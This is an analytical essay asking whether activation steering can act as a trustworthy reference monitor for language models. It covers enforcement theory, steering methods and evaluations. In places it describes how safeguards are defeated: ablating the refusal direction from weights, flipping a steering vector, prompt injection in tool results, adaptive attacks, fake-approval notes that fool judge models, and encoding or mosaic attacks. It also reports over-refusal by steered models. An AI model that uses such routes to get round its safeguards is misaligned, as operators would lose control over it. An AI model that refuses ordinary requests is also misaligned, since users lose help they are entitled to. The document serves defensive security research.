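# Can activation steering serve as a trustworthy runtime enforcement layer?

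## What is a reference monitor, and what is activation steering?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters fixed in training, unchanged. Researchers first used the method to study models and to shift the tone or topic of their text. Some now propose it as a safeguard that makes a model refuse dangerous requests or ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. The reference monitor, a much older idea from computer security, is a safeguard inside a running system that checks every access a program attempts. The panel that recommended it to the US Air Force in 1972 set three requirements for it. Comparing steering against those requirements is one way to judge whether an operator can rely on it to enforce a policy.

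### The shared computer and the malicious user

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents a panel's findings. The Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same machines, for users with different clearances, including some with none. The alternatives, using separate computers or clearing everyone to the highest level, were expensive. The panel thought its plan might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

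Older machines had served one user at a time, so staff could isolate each job and guard it according to its contents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained that under time-sharing, programs and data belonging to several people sat in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart. Operating systems of the period gave some protection against accidents, such as a faulty program accessing another user's memory, but they had no adequate defence against a person with a legitimate account who wrote programs to break in. The panel called this person the malicious user regardless of motive, because a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee pose the same technical problem.

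Patching known holes did not solve the problem. The military had sent "tiger teams" to break into its own systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson added that even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure, because nobody could know which holes the team had missed. This point matters just as much for AI systems.

The panel's alternative was to put one mechanism between programs and everything they might touch. It divides the system into subjects, which do things (users and their programs), and objects, which subjects act on (files, devices, other programs). A table lists the subjects down the side and the objects along the top, and each cell records what that subject may do to that object: read it, write to it, execute it, or nothing. Whenever a program reaches for an object, the mechanism looks up the cell and allows or blocks the attempt. "Reference monitor"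 is the name of the concept, and the hardware and software that carry it out are the "reference validation mechanism". Anderson required three things of that mechanism:

- It must be "tamper proof". If the people under its control can alter it or switch it off, its checks are worth nothing.
- It "must always be invoked". Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two requirements itself. The usual modern name for this requirement is complete mediation.
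- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and those tests must be complete. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that the check works correctly in every case. The short name is verifiable.

The report applied the three requirements to the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof either.

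The concept's proponents also stated its limits. It assumes that the system knows who each user is, that guards and locks protect the building, that communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. It still requires trust in whoever builds the mechanism, since a builder can leave a trapdoor in it, so the panel wanted staff with security clearances to write the security code.

Its wording survives in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards institute that received a minor update in August 2025. The catalogue's reference monitor control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, specifies a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test completely. None of the catalogue's standard baselines makes the control mandatory, even for high-impact systems. Designers of AI agents,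 which are models that act through software tools, have also adopted the idea. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each action at the point where an agent calls a tool. Activation steering works inside the model, before it has produced any action to check.

### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It first converts each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in many steering experiments, the list has 1,600 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token.

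Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them, with some details left out, roughly like this for the token at position *i*:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first term, attention, uses the activations of the current token and all earlier tokens. The second, a small network called an MLP, uses only the current token's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for each possible next token. Because attention doesn't use later tokens, steering at one token can affect everything after it but nothing before it.

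The model does this work in two phases. In prefill it processes its input: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, and any web page or email that a tool has fetched. It stores intermediate results for every input token. In decoding it writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token draws on the stored results. An edit that an operator makes only during prefill therefore still influences the reply.

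### Finding a vector and adding it

A steering vector is a direction in the space of a model's activations. Researchers usually find one by comparing examples. To get a vector for refusal, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at the same layer and position, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 requests of each kind. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and every token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply, then chose the one that performed best on another 32 requests of each kind.

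The operator steers the model by adding a multiple of the vector to the activation or subtracting it. The size of the multiple is called the dose. Some methods train the vector instead of computing it from averages, and some edits remove a direction entirely.

A direction that distinguishes two kinds of text does not necessarily control the model's behaviour. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) built a steering defence against hidden instructions and had to reject most candidate directions. Two of them cleanly separated attacks from ordinary content but did not steer the model. His procedure therefore tests each candidate on fresh examples, where the model must follow injected instructions less often when the direction is subtracted and more often when it is added.

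The edit happens in the serving software. Operators run models on an inference engine, a program that handles requests and is designed to use the hardware efficiently; vLLM is a major open-source example. A hook is a small piece of code that the engine runs at a chosen layer, where it can read the activation or replace it. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that does both. In passive mode, the plug-in copies activations for later analysis and leaves the model's output alone. This mode is enough for a probe, a small classifier that reads activations to estimate, for example, whether an agent's next action will follow an injected instruction. In active mode, the plug-in changes the activations. A configuration file gives the steering method, the layers, the coefficient (which sets the steering strength) and the location of the vector, and an individual request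 can override these settings.

Such a hook is simple. The one in *VERS* (2026), a system for steering reasoning models, stores only a vector and a schedule, and its developers run audits to confirm that the edits happen at the eligible tokens. Steering also slows a model fairly little. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, editing every token at all 28 layers reduced the number of tokens per second by 12.3% for short outputs and 6.5% for long ones when the engine handled many requests together. *EasySteer* can also limit an edit to particular tokens, positions or phases.

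Russinovich's defence uses that kind of control. During prefill, at three layers, the hook subtracts a fixed vector from the activation of every token inside a tool result, regardless of the text's content. It does not apply this subtraction to the user's message or the model's own words, so the model processes an input without tool results exactly as it would without the hook. The operator must be able to modify activations and have a record of where each tool result begins and ends.

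### A short history

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces activation steering to work from 2020 that used a classifier to nudge a model's activations, and to a 2022 method that searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, a slow process of repeated small corrections. Turner and colleagues found vectors without that search. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the result to the activations for other prompts. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions used wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. The effect on toxicity was smaller. The average toxicity score of one model, OPT, fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and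 its writing became less fluent.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the area a more general form by distinguishing between reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling the model by changing them. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a later survey, keeps this distinction. Zou, Phan and colleagues described three basic edits: adding a vector, adding it with a sign that depends on the current activation, and projecting a direction out. They warned that what works for reading may fail for control.

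Vectors made from a single word pair are noisy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite. The researchers added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector added, and advised a balanced diet with the same vector subtracted. For refusal, the larger of the two models tested gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Steering hardly changed sycophancy on the same kind of test, and strong steering made the model's free text worse.

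Arditi and colleagues then made steering much more relevant to security by finding a single direction that largely governed refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggested that steering might be used to enforce refusals from inside a model, or to disable them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between more refusals and more mistaken refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful even while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal, which suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. *When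 is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several reports that one fixed steering strength often works poorly across varied inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) documents failures of steering but also notes that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on new examples), leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to apply.

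### Five parties who might want the safeguard to fail

Anderson's panel had one main adversary in mind. A steered model has at least five, and they differ in what they can reach.

| Party | Can change | Normally cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The prompt, over many attempts | The weights, the vector, the hook |
| An author of content the model reads | A web page, email or document that a tool fetches | The user's message, the system prompt, the server |
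| A customer who fine-tunes the model | The training examples, and through them the weights | The vector and the hook, if the provider runs the server |
| A holder of the weights | Everything about their own copy | Another operator's server, tools and passwords |
| Someone with access to the server | The hook, its settings and the vector file | Whatever their permissions exclude |

A user attacks with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users usually can't access the hook, but this depends on how the operator sets up the service. Ko and colleagues' plug-in accepts steering settings with each request, so if an operator forwarded those settings unchanged from public requests, users could choose the steering strength themselves.

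In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in outside content that a model will read on another person's behalf. The user may be innocent. In Russinovich's threat model, the attacker controls only what arrives in tool results and cannot change the tools' definitions or run code on the server. He excludes cases where the user has told the model to obey a document, since following its instructions is then arguably correct.

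Customers who fine-tune a model may disrupt steering without meaning any harm. Many providers let customers train a copy of a model on their own examples while the provider continues to serve it. The provider computed the steering vector from the old weights, and the new weights may produce different activations. Panickssery and colleagues reported an early sign of trouble. The refusal score went down when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on their refusal examples and then added the refusal vector.

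Someone who downloads an open model's weights can do more, such as running the model without any hook or making a steering edit permanent. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and showed that this has the same effect as removing it from the activations at run time. The edit required no training and no examples of harmful answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 7.0% of harmful requests before the edit and 79.2% after it. An attacker can also use a copy of the weights to rehearse attacks on someone else's service, though the copy gives no access to that service's tools or accounts.

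An intruder or a careless administrator with access to the server could defeat the safeguard without changing the model's weights, by setting the steering strength to zero, replacing the vector or unloading the plug-in. Reversing the vector's sign is worse than switching the safeguard off. When Russinovich reversed it in validation tests, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed injected instructions rose from 13.5% to 55.8%.

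### How researchers score a safeguard

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. It depends heavily on how success is judged and under what conditions, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable. Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests and a classifier to judge whether each answer had got past refusal. The attack success rate for their edited Llama-2 7B was 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. In tests on agents, Russinovich sometimes counts an attack as successful when the model carries out the injected action, and sometimes only when it delivers the attacker's exact text.

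An attack's measured success rate also depends on how much the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or improved with feedback from it. Russinovich tests adaptive attackers of several strengths. One sees only the model's output and keeps rewording the prompt. Another rebuilds the defence from the published recipe and practises on the copy. The strongest has the exact vector and dose, and searches for wording that works by using gradients, which show how small changes to the text would alter the result. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks doesn't show that the defence would stop new ones, much as a tiger team's failure to break into an Air Force system didn't show that the system was secure.

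A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate while making the model useless, for example through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the model Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, it declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. An agent can fail in a related way by ceasing to act. Russinovich therefore checks how often the steered model takes no action on ordinary tasks, and rejects any defence that gets its low attack success rate by refusing to act.

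## Which policies can a runtime mechanism enforce, and is steering such a mechanism?

Anderson's panel wanted to justify a claim about every run of a system, including runs nobody had thought of. Later work established which policies allow such a claim. This depends on what the mechanism can observe and how it can respond.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that monitor the steps of a running program and halt it when the next step would break the policy. These mechanisms have information only about the current run so far, not about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs.

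This restricts the policies the monitor can enforce. It has to judge each run on its own and reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. It also can't allow an unacceptable partial run on the chance that later steps will fix it, because the program might stop at that point. Schneider showed that a monitor under these conditions can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could make acceptable. A safety property in this technical sense need not have anything to do with harm.

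Access control is a safety property, since a forbidden access is a violation the moment it occurs. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because an answer could still arrive after any wait. "No secret information leaks" is not a safety property either. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on whether a different secret would have changed the message, and the monitor observes only the run that took place. The monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, such as a ban on all messages once the program has read the secret, but this also stops some harmless runs.

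Schneider represented these policies as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols that stand for the program's steps, and a transition function that gives the permitted next states for each state and symbol. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and halts the program if it is about to take a step for which the automaton has no transition.

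### An email agent under a simple rule

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its files and email, under the policy "after reading a customer file, send nothing outside the company". This adapts Schneider's example, which forbids sending any message after reading a file. The policy needs only two states. The agent starts as "clean" and becomes "exposed" when it opens a customer file.

| Current state | The agent requests | Monitor's response | Next state |
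|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read a customer file | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else, including outside email | Allow | Clean |
| Exposed | Send to an outside address | Halt the agent | None |
| Exposed | Anything else, including internal email | Allow | Exposed |

The agent emails a supplier about a delivery, then opens a customer's file and sends a summary to a colleague. The monitor allows all of this. But the file contains a hidden instruction to forward the summary to an outside address. When the agent follows the instruction and tries to forward the summary, the monitor halts the agent.

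The monitor didn't have to recognise the hidden instruction, understand the summary or work out why the agent wanted to send it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for agents that carry out security work. The guarantee holds however the agent behaves, even if it is deliberately breaking its rules, as long as every relevant effect passes through a correct monitor before it happens.

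The rule is crude, since it would also block a harmless reply to the supplier once the agent had opened the file. Its exactness depends on how "read" and "send" are defined. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that whoever writes the policy must identify them all. Here they might include calendar invitations, web requests with data in the address, and a mailing list with one outside member. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule, which counts an outside send after a confidential read as a disclosure. It limits its evidence to declared routes, because inspecting source code can't reveal every effect a machine might have.

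### Monitors that can hold and insert events

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) models them as edit automata, which can suppress a step the program requests and insert steps on its behalf.

Suppose the company also requires an archive copy of every outside email, so a run that sends one does not comply until the agent archives a copy. When the agent requests the send, a monitor that can only halt must either allow it, knowing the agent may never make the copy, or stop a run that might have complied. An edit automaton can hold the email until the agent requests the archive copy and then release both. Ligatti and his co-authors proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and many other policies, including those that treat a group of steps as one transaction.

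They also defined what it means for a monitor to enforce a policy properly. Let σ be the sequence of steps the program requests and τ the sequence that takes effect.

- **Soundness:** for every σ, the resulting τ obeys the policy.
- **Transparency:** if σ already obeys the policy, τ is equivalent to σ.

A monitor that blocks everything is sound for most policies, but it is useless. A useful monitor must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant behavior unchanged, and over-refusal violates this requirement. Transparency alone is not enough either, because a monitor that allows everything is perfectly transparent but enforces nothing.

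A monitor can hold an action only if the program can carry on without the action's real effect. As Ligatti and colleagues noted, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Ray (2026) applied this theory to AI agents that use tools in *What Can Be Enforced?* He proved that a gate that must decide before each irreversible action, and can't hold actions for later, enforces strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. *Kairos* (2026) recovers some of the edit automaton's power by holding an agent's outgoing effects. If the monitor later refuses one, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had succeeded.

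### Events a monitor can see but cannot prevent

Schneider knew that monitors still could not enforce some safety properties, because no monitor can stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) added this limit to the theory by distinguishing controllable events, which the mechanism can block, from events that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that bars logins for three time units after a failure, because it sees the failure and can block the login. But if a rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request, the violation is completed by a clock tick, which the monitor cannot block.

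Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold. Each violation must already be irreparable at some event the monitor could have blocked, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a partial run can still comply, and a system that has done nothing must count as compliant. In the email example, a customer might send the agent an unrequested file. The monitor can't prevent this, but it can switch to "exposed" and block what follows, so the rule remains enforceable.

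The same distinction applies to text. Once a service has shown a user part of an answer, it can't take it back, so a monitor has to act before release. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) enforces policies about text patterns by holding back the piece of output that would complete a forbidden pattern.

### Where steering fits

All the monitors above compare a requested event with a policy. An always-on steering edit such as Russinovich's makes no such comparison, and it acts only while the model reads tool results. If the company used it on the email agent, the model would be less likely to adopt the instruction hidden in the customer file. But if the model still adopted the instruction and asked to send the email outside the company, the edit would not act on that request, and the email would go out.

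Steering more closely resembles program modification, a kind of mechanism that Schneider left outside his class. In software fault isolation, for example, a tool inserts instructions into a program before it runs to check or correct memory addresses, so the program never attempts an illegal access. Schneider required a modified program to be equivalent to the original except where it aborts a forbidden run. Steering doesn't meet that condition. Russinovich's edit also affects harmless tool results, and Russinovich describes the resulting loss of performance on ordinary tasks as a trade-off for the defence.

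Gated steering, which applies an edit only when a detector fires, looks more like a monitor. But the detector usually reads activations, while the policy concerns outputs and actions. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, show how far a formal guarantee can go under this arrangement. They train small neural networks to score activations as safe or unsafe. For a single score *b*, an activation *h* counts as safe when *b(h)* ≥ 0. If the model's activation falls outside the safe region during decoding, the method looks for the smallest change to its movement *u*, the step from the previous token's activation to the current one, that satisfies

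∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves, and α sets the strength of the correction. The condition forces a negative score to rise, and to rise faster when the activation is further from the safe region. Under assumptions about how activations behave over one small step, this provably keeps safe activations safe and pushes unsafe ones back.

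The proof covers activations, and Tran and colleagues state that it depends on the learned scores capturing the intended property and gives no worst-case guarantee for the text. One reason for caution is that the training labels mark every token in an unsafe response as unsafe, including the harmless ones, so the boundary at best approximates harm. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate of nine standard attacks fell from 19.5% to zero, but an attack that adapted to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%. On Llama-2 7B, the same adaptive attack fell from 72% to 1.6%. The theorem is the same for both models, so the difference must come from something it doesn't cover.

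For steering to enforce a policy by itself, someone would have to prove that the edit leaves the activations in some known region for every input, and that the rest of the model cannot produce an event that breaks the policy from any point in that region. *BarrierSteer* gives a conditional proof of the first claim but does not prove the second.

The second proof is especially difficult because of how models choose tokens. Models usually compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. If the serving software samples from all of them, steering can make a forbidden output very rare but not impossible. Software that always picks the most likely token avoids this problem, but someone would still need to show that the forbidden token is never the most likely. Removing the token from the list of candidates would guarantee that it is never chosen, but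 that is a check on the output and doesn't require steering.

Steering could stop data from being sent in ways that an event monitor misses. The monitor's email rule has to list every way of sending data, whereas an edit that stops the model from adopting a hidden instruction acts before the model has chosen one. This is a good reason to use steering alongside a monitor, but it doesn't supply the missing proof.

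### The objection that harm has no exact definition

A defender of steering could call this standard unfair. Many steering safeguards are meant to prevent harmful text. Nobody can define harmful text exactly, so nobody could prove that any mechanism blocks all of it.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic constraints, such as "contains no word from this list", from semantic ones, such as "gives no instructions for illegal activities". Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's code will produce a forbidden class of behaviour. A perfect malware filter is therefore impossible in theory. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory, but recognising malware is hard in practice too.

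Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to encode its answer, for instance by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet, and decode it afterwards. If a censor permits some texts and forbids others, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. A censor that has access only to the permitted text can't distinguish a harmless text from an encoded forbidden one, so it must permit everything or forbid everything. The proof allows any reversible code, including one whose key contains as much information as the message, and a user with such a key already had the forbidden content. But ordinary encryption uses short keys, so the problem remains in practice.

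Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic" attacks, in which a user requests the harmless components of ransomware in separate conversations and then assembles them.

Steering may avoid part of this. The encoding argument applies to a censor that sees only finished text. The model presumably has to represent the plain content before encoding it, and a steering edit could act at that stage. Mosaic attacks would still work, because each request is harmless on its own. A proof would also have to define the content to be stopped.

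The objection fails for policies over well-defined actions. Ordinary code can check whether an address is outside the company. Ray's example of an assistant that handles email and payments includes both exact policies and policies that require judgment. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is exact, but "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" depends on whether a text contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can decide. Ray proves that, for any fixed information available to it, such a judge can reduce missed violations only so far without blocking more legitimate actions. Attackers can also cause the judge to miss more violations. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judge models he tested this way.

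Many practical rules can be checked exactly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% didn't state verifiable requirements. It then analysed 126 requirements for customer-service, in-car and medical-records agents. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), mostly through simple checks on tool calls. The rest concerned tone, invented information, the order of a procedure and common-sense judgment. These agents have narrow jobs, and a language model wrote the medical requirements, so the share for a general-purpose assistant could be much lower.

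An operator can sometimes replace a vague rule with a narrower, exact one. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code can't reliably judge what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". For rules that nobody can narrow this way, *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that no formal, decidable policy language exists yet and that current guardrails rely on language-model classifiers.

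The objection holds for policies about meaning, and it applies to filters as much as to steering. For those policies, it is reasonable to require a measured error rate against a stated kind of attacker, and operators shouldn't call the result enforcement. Policies about actions should still be held to the full standard, because a monitor can meet it.

### A rubric for steering safeguards

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that a reference monitor is always relative to a policy, so an assessment should begin by stating that policy, in terms of actions where possible. Two of Anderson's requirements can be tested even if the policy is vague, because checking whether the steering hook ran on every request, or whether a user can change the steering strength, doesn't require a definition of harm.

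Verification is harder, and tests of the original model can't replace tests of the steered one. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, steering puts a model into internal states that almost surely no prompt could produce.

| Requirement | What would count as meeting it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The edit runs on every request, at every layer and token in its specification, and every route to a policy-relevant output or action depends on the edited activations | A log showing that the hook ran, if the model can reach the forbidden action by a route the edit doesn't affect |
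| Tamperproof | The people and content under control cannot change the vector, dose, detector or hook, and cannot cancel the edit's effect through prompts, tool results or fine-tuning | File permissions that protect the vector, if an attacker can write text that offsets it |
| Verifiable | For an action policy, a proof or complete test that the steered model never produces a violating action. For a policy over meaning, only a weaker standard is available: error rates for the exact deployed configuration, with the test population and the attacker's knowledge stated | A short, readable hook, if its effect depends on billions of weights that nobody has analysed |

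## How is a steering safeguard built?

Builders of a steering safeguard must choose the examples used to compute the steering direction, the kind of edit, its strength, the layer, the token positions and, in gated designs, the detector's threshold. The policy determines few of these settings, so builders find them by trial and error on test prompts. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the combination of settings and the model that were tested.

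### Choosing the examples

The builder needs two sets of text that differ in the target behavior and in as little else as possible, because any other difference ends up in the vector too. If the harmful requests were mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, the vector would partly separate chemistry from cooking.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using the same questions on both sides of the comparison. It paired each of 100 ordinary instructions with refusing and complying openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered.

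To find a direction for honesty, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). In each, the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model itself writes both the honest and the dishonest answer.

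### Turning examples into a direction

The usual method is the difference in means. If μ₊ is the average activation for one set and μ₋ the average for the other, the direction is

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a list of numbers. The norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by it gives d a length of 1.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only three numbers. In two examples where it follows an instruction hidden in an email, the activations are (2, 5, 1) and (4, 5, −1), with an average of (3, 5, 0). In two examples where it ignores the instruction, they are (2, 1, 1) and (4, 1, −1), with an average of (3, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 4, 0), so d = (0, 1, 0), and the second number tracks the unwanted behavior. In a real model, the direction usually spreads across thousands of numbers.

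Herbster and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations and used its weights as the steering direction. They compared this direction with the difference in means using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. The average similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 for three of their four combinations of model and trait, and 0.80 for honesty on Qwen3.6-27B, where the two sets of activations overlapped more. The classifier also supplies a boundary between the two sets, which some gated designs need.

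### What the edit does to an activation

Suppose the toy model's activation at one token of a new email is h = (3, 4, 0). Its component along d is the dot product h · d = 4, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The common edits change h as follows.

| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector, with dose α = −2 | h + αd | (3, 2, 0) |
| Add it, then restore the norm | ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖ | about (4.16, 2.77, 0) |
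| Remove the component | h − (h · d) d | (3, 0, 0) |
| Cap the component at τ = 1 | h − max(h · d − τ, 0) d | (3, 1, 0) |
| Rotate to θ = 60° from d | h − P + ‖P‖ (cos θ d + sin θ e) | about (4.33, 2.5, 0) |

In the last row, P is the part of h that lies in a chosen plane, and e is a second direction in that plane, perpendicular to d. With e = (1, 0, 0), P equals h.

These edits differ most on activations with little of the unwanted component. Subtracting 2d from (3, 0.5, 0) gives (3, −1.5, 0), which overshoots zero and may fall outside the range the model normally uses. The cap leaves this activation unchanged.

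Rotating activations makes the steering strength easier to set. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) points out that activations get much longer in later layers, and the same subtraction turns a longer activation less. Subtracting 2d turns (3, 4, 0) by about 19 degrees away from d, but turns the ten-times-longer (30, 40, 0) by only 1.4 degrees. The angle matters because models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. The paper also shows that once the length is fixed, adding a vector and removing a component are both rotations. Removing the component along d turns the activation to 90 degrees from d.

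Rotating every activation to one angle in a fixed plane discards information. At 90 degrees, (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0) both become (5, 0, 0), whereas removing the second component keeps them distinct as (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0). *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that this rotation method worked poorly against sycophancy. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, honesty did not rise steadily with the angle. The paper attributes this to the single fixed angle, which it considers adequate for on-or-off behaviors such as refusal.

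Keeping an activation's norm, or length, fixed can also harm fluency when steering is strong. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared six steering edits on seven models, targeting truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only an activation's direction recognised these concepts about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance. But under strong steering, making the activation 20% longer than the original improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the target behavior. Aparin and Gaintseva tested one layer per model and did not test refusal.

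### Choosing the layer, positions and dose

Vu and Nguyen take candidate directions from different layers and automatically choose the one most similar to the rest. Herbster and colleagues instead tested each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B at several doses. They kept the setting with the best honesty or compassion score among those that preserved at least 90% of the text's normal coherence. The best layer was 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. Large doses of a fixed compassion vector badly damaged the text when applied beyond layer 30. The best layers differ between model families, so developers must repeat the search for each new model.

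The choice of token positions can matter even more. Herbster and colleagues tested Llama with a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes, and its average honesty score was 24 out of 100. Adding a fixed honesty vector at every token, including those in the prompt, raised the score to 75. Adding the same vector at the same layer and dose to just the reply tokens raised it only to 38. An edit limited to the reply leaves the stored results for the prompt unchanged.

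Doses are hard to compare across papers because each scales its vectors differently. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) rescales all its vectors to a common length before applying them. Herbster and colleagues define a dose of 1 as the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest activation. Their best fixed honesty edit used a dose of 4, so it moved activations four times as far as the gap it was meant to close. Too high a dose can have obvious effects. At a dose of 4 or more, the fixed compassion vector lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

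When an operator installs several hooks, their order can change the result. Suppose d = (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4, 0). If one hook subtracts 2d and a second hook at the same layer then removes the component along d, the result is (3, 0, 0), so the first hook has no effect. In the opposite order, the result is (3, −2, 0). An operator who steers for both safety and tone therefore needs to test the two edits together.

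### Always-on and gated designs

An always-on edit, such as Russinovich's subtraction inside tool results, has no detector that an attacker could evade, but it also affects harmless inputs. This is a serious drawback for edits that induce refusal. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to every input of a small Qwen model, the model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

A gate leaves most harmless inputs unedited, but its detector can be wrong. When it misses an attack, the model runs unsteered, and a false alarm applies the full edit to a harmless request. The safeguard works only when the detector flags an attack and the edit then stops it. For example, if the detector flagged 90% of the attacks that would succeed without steering, and the edit stopped 90% of those flagged, the safeguard would stop 81% overall.

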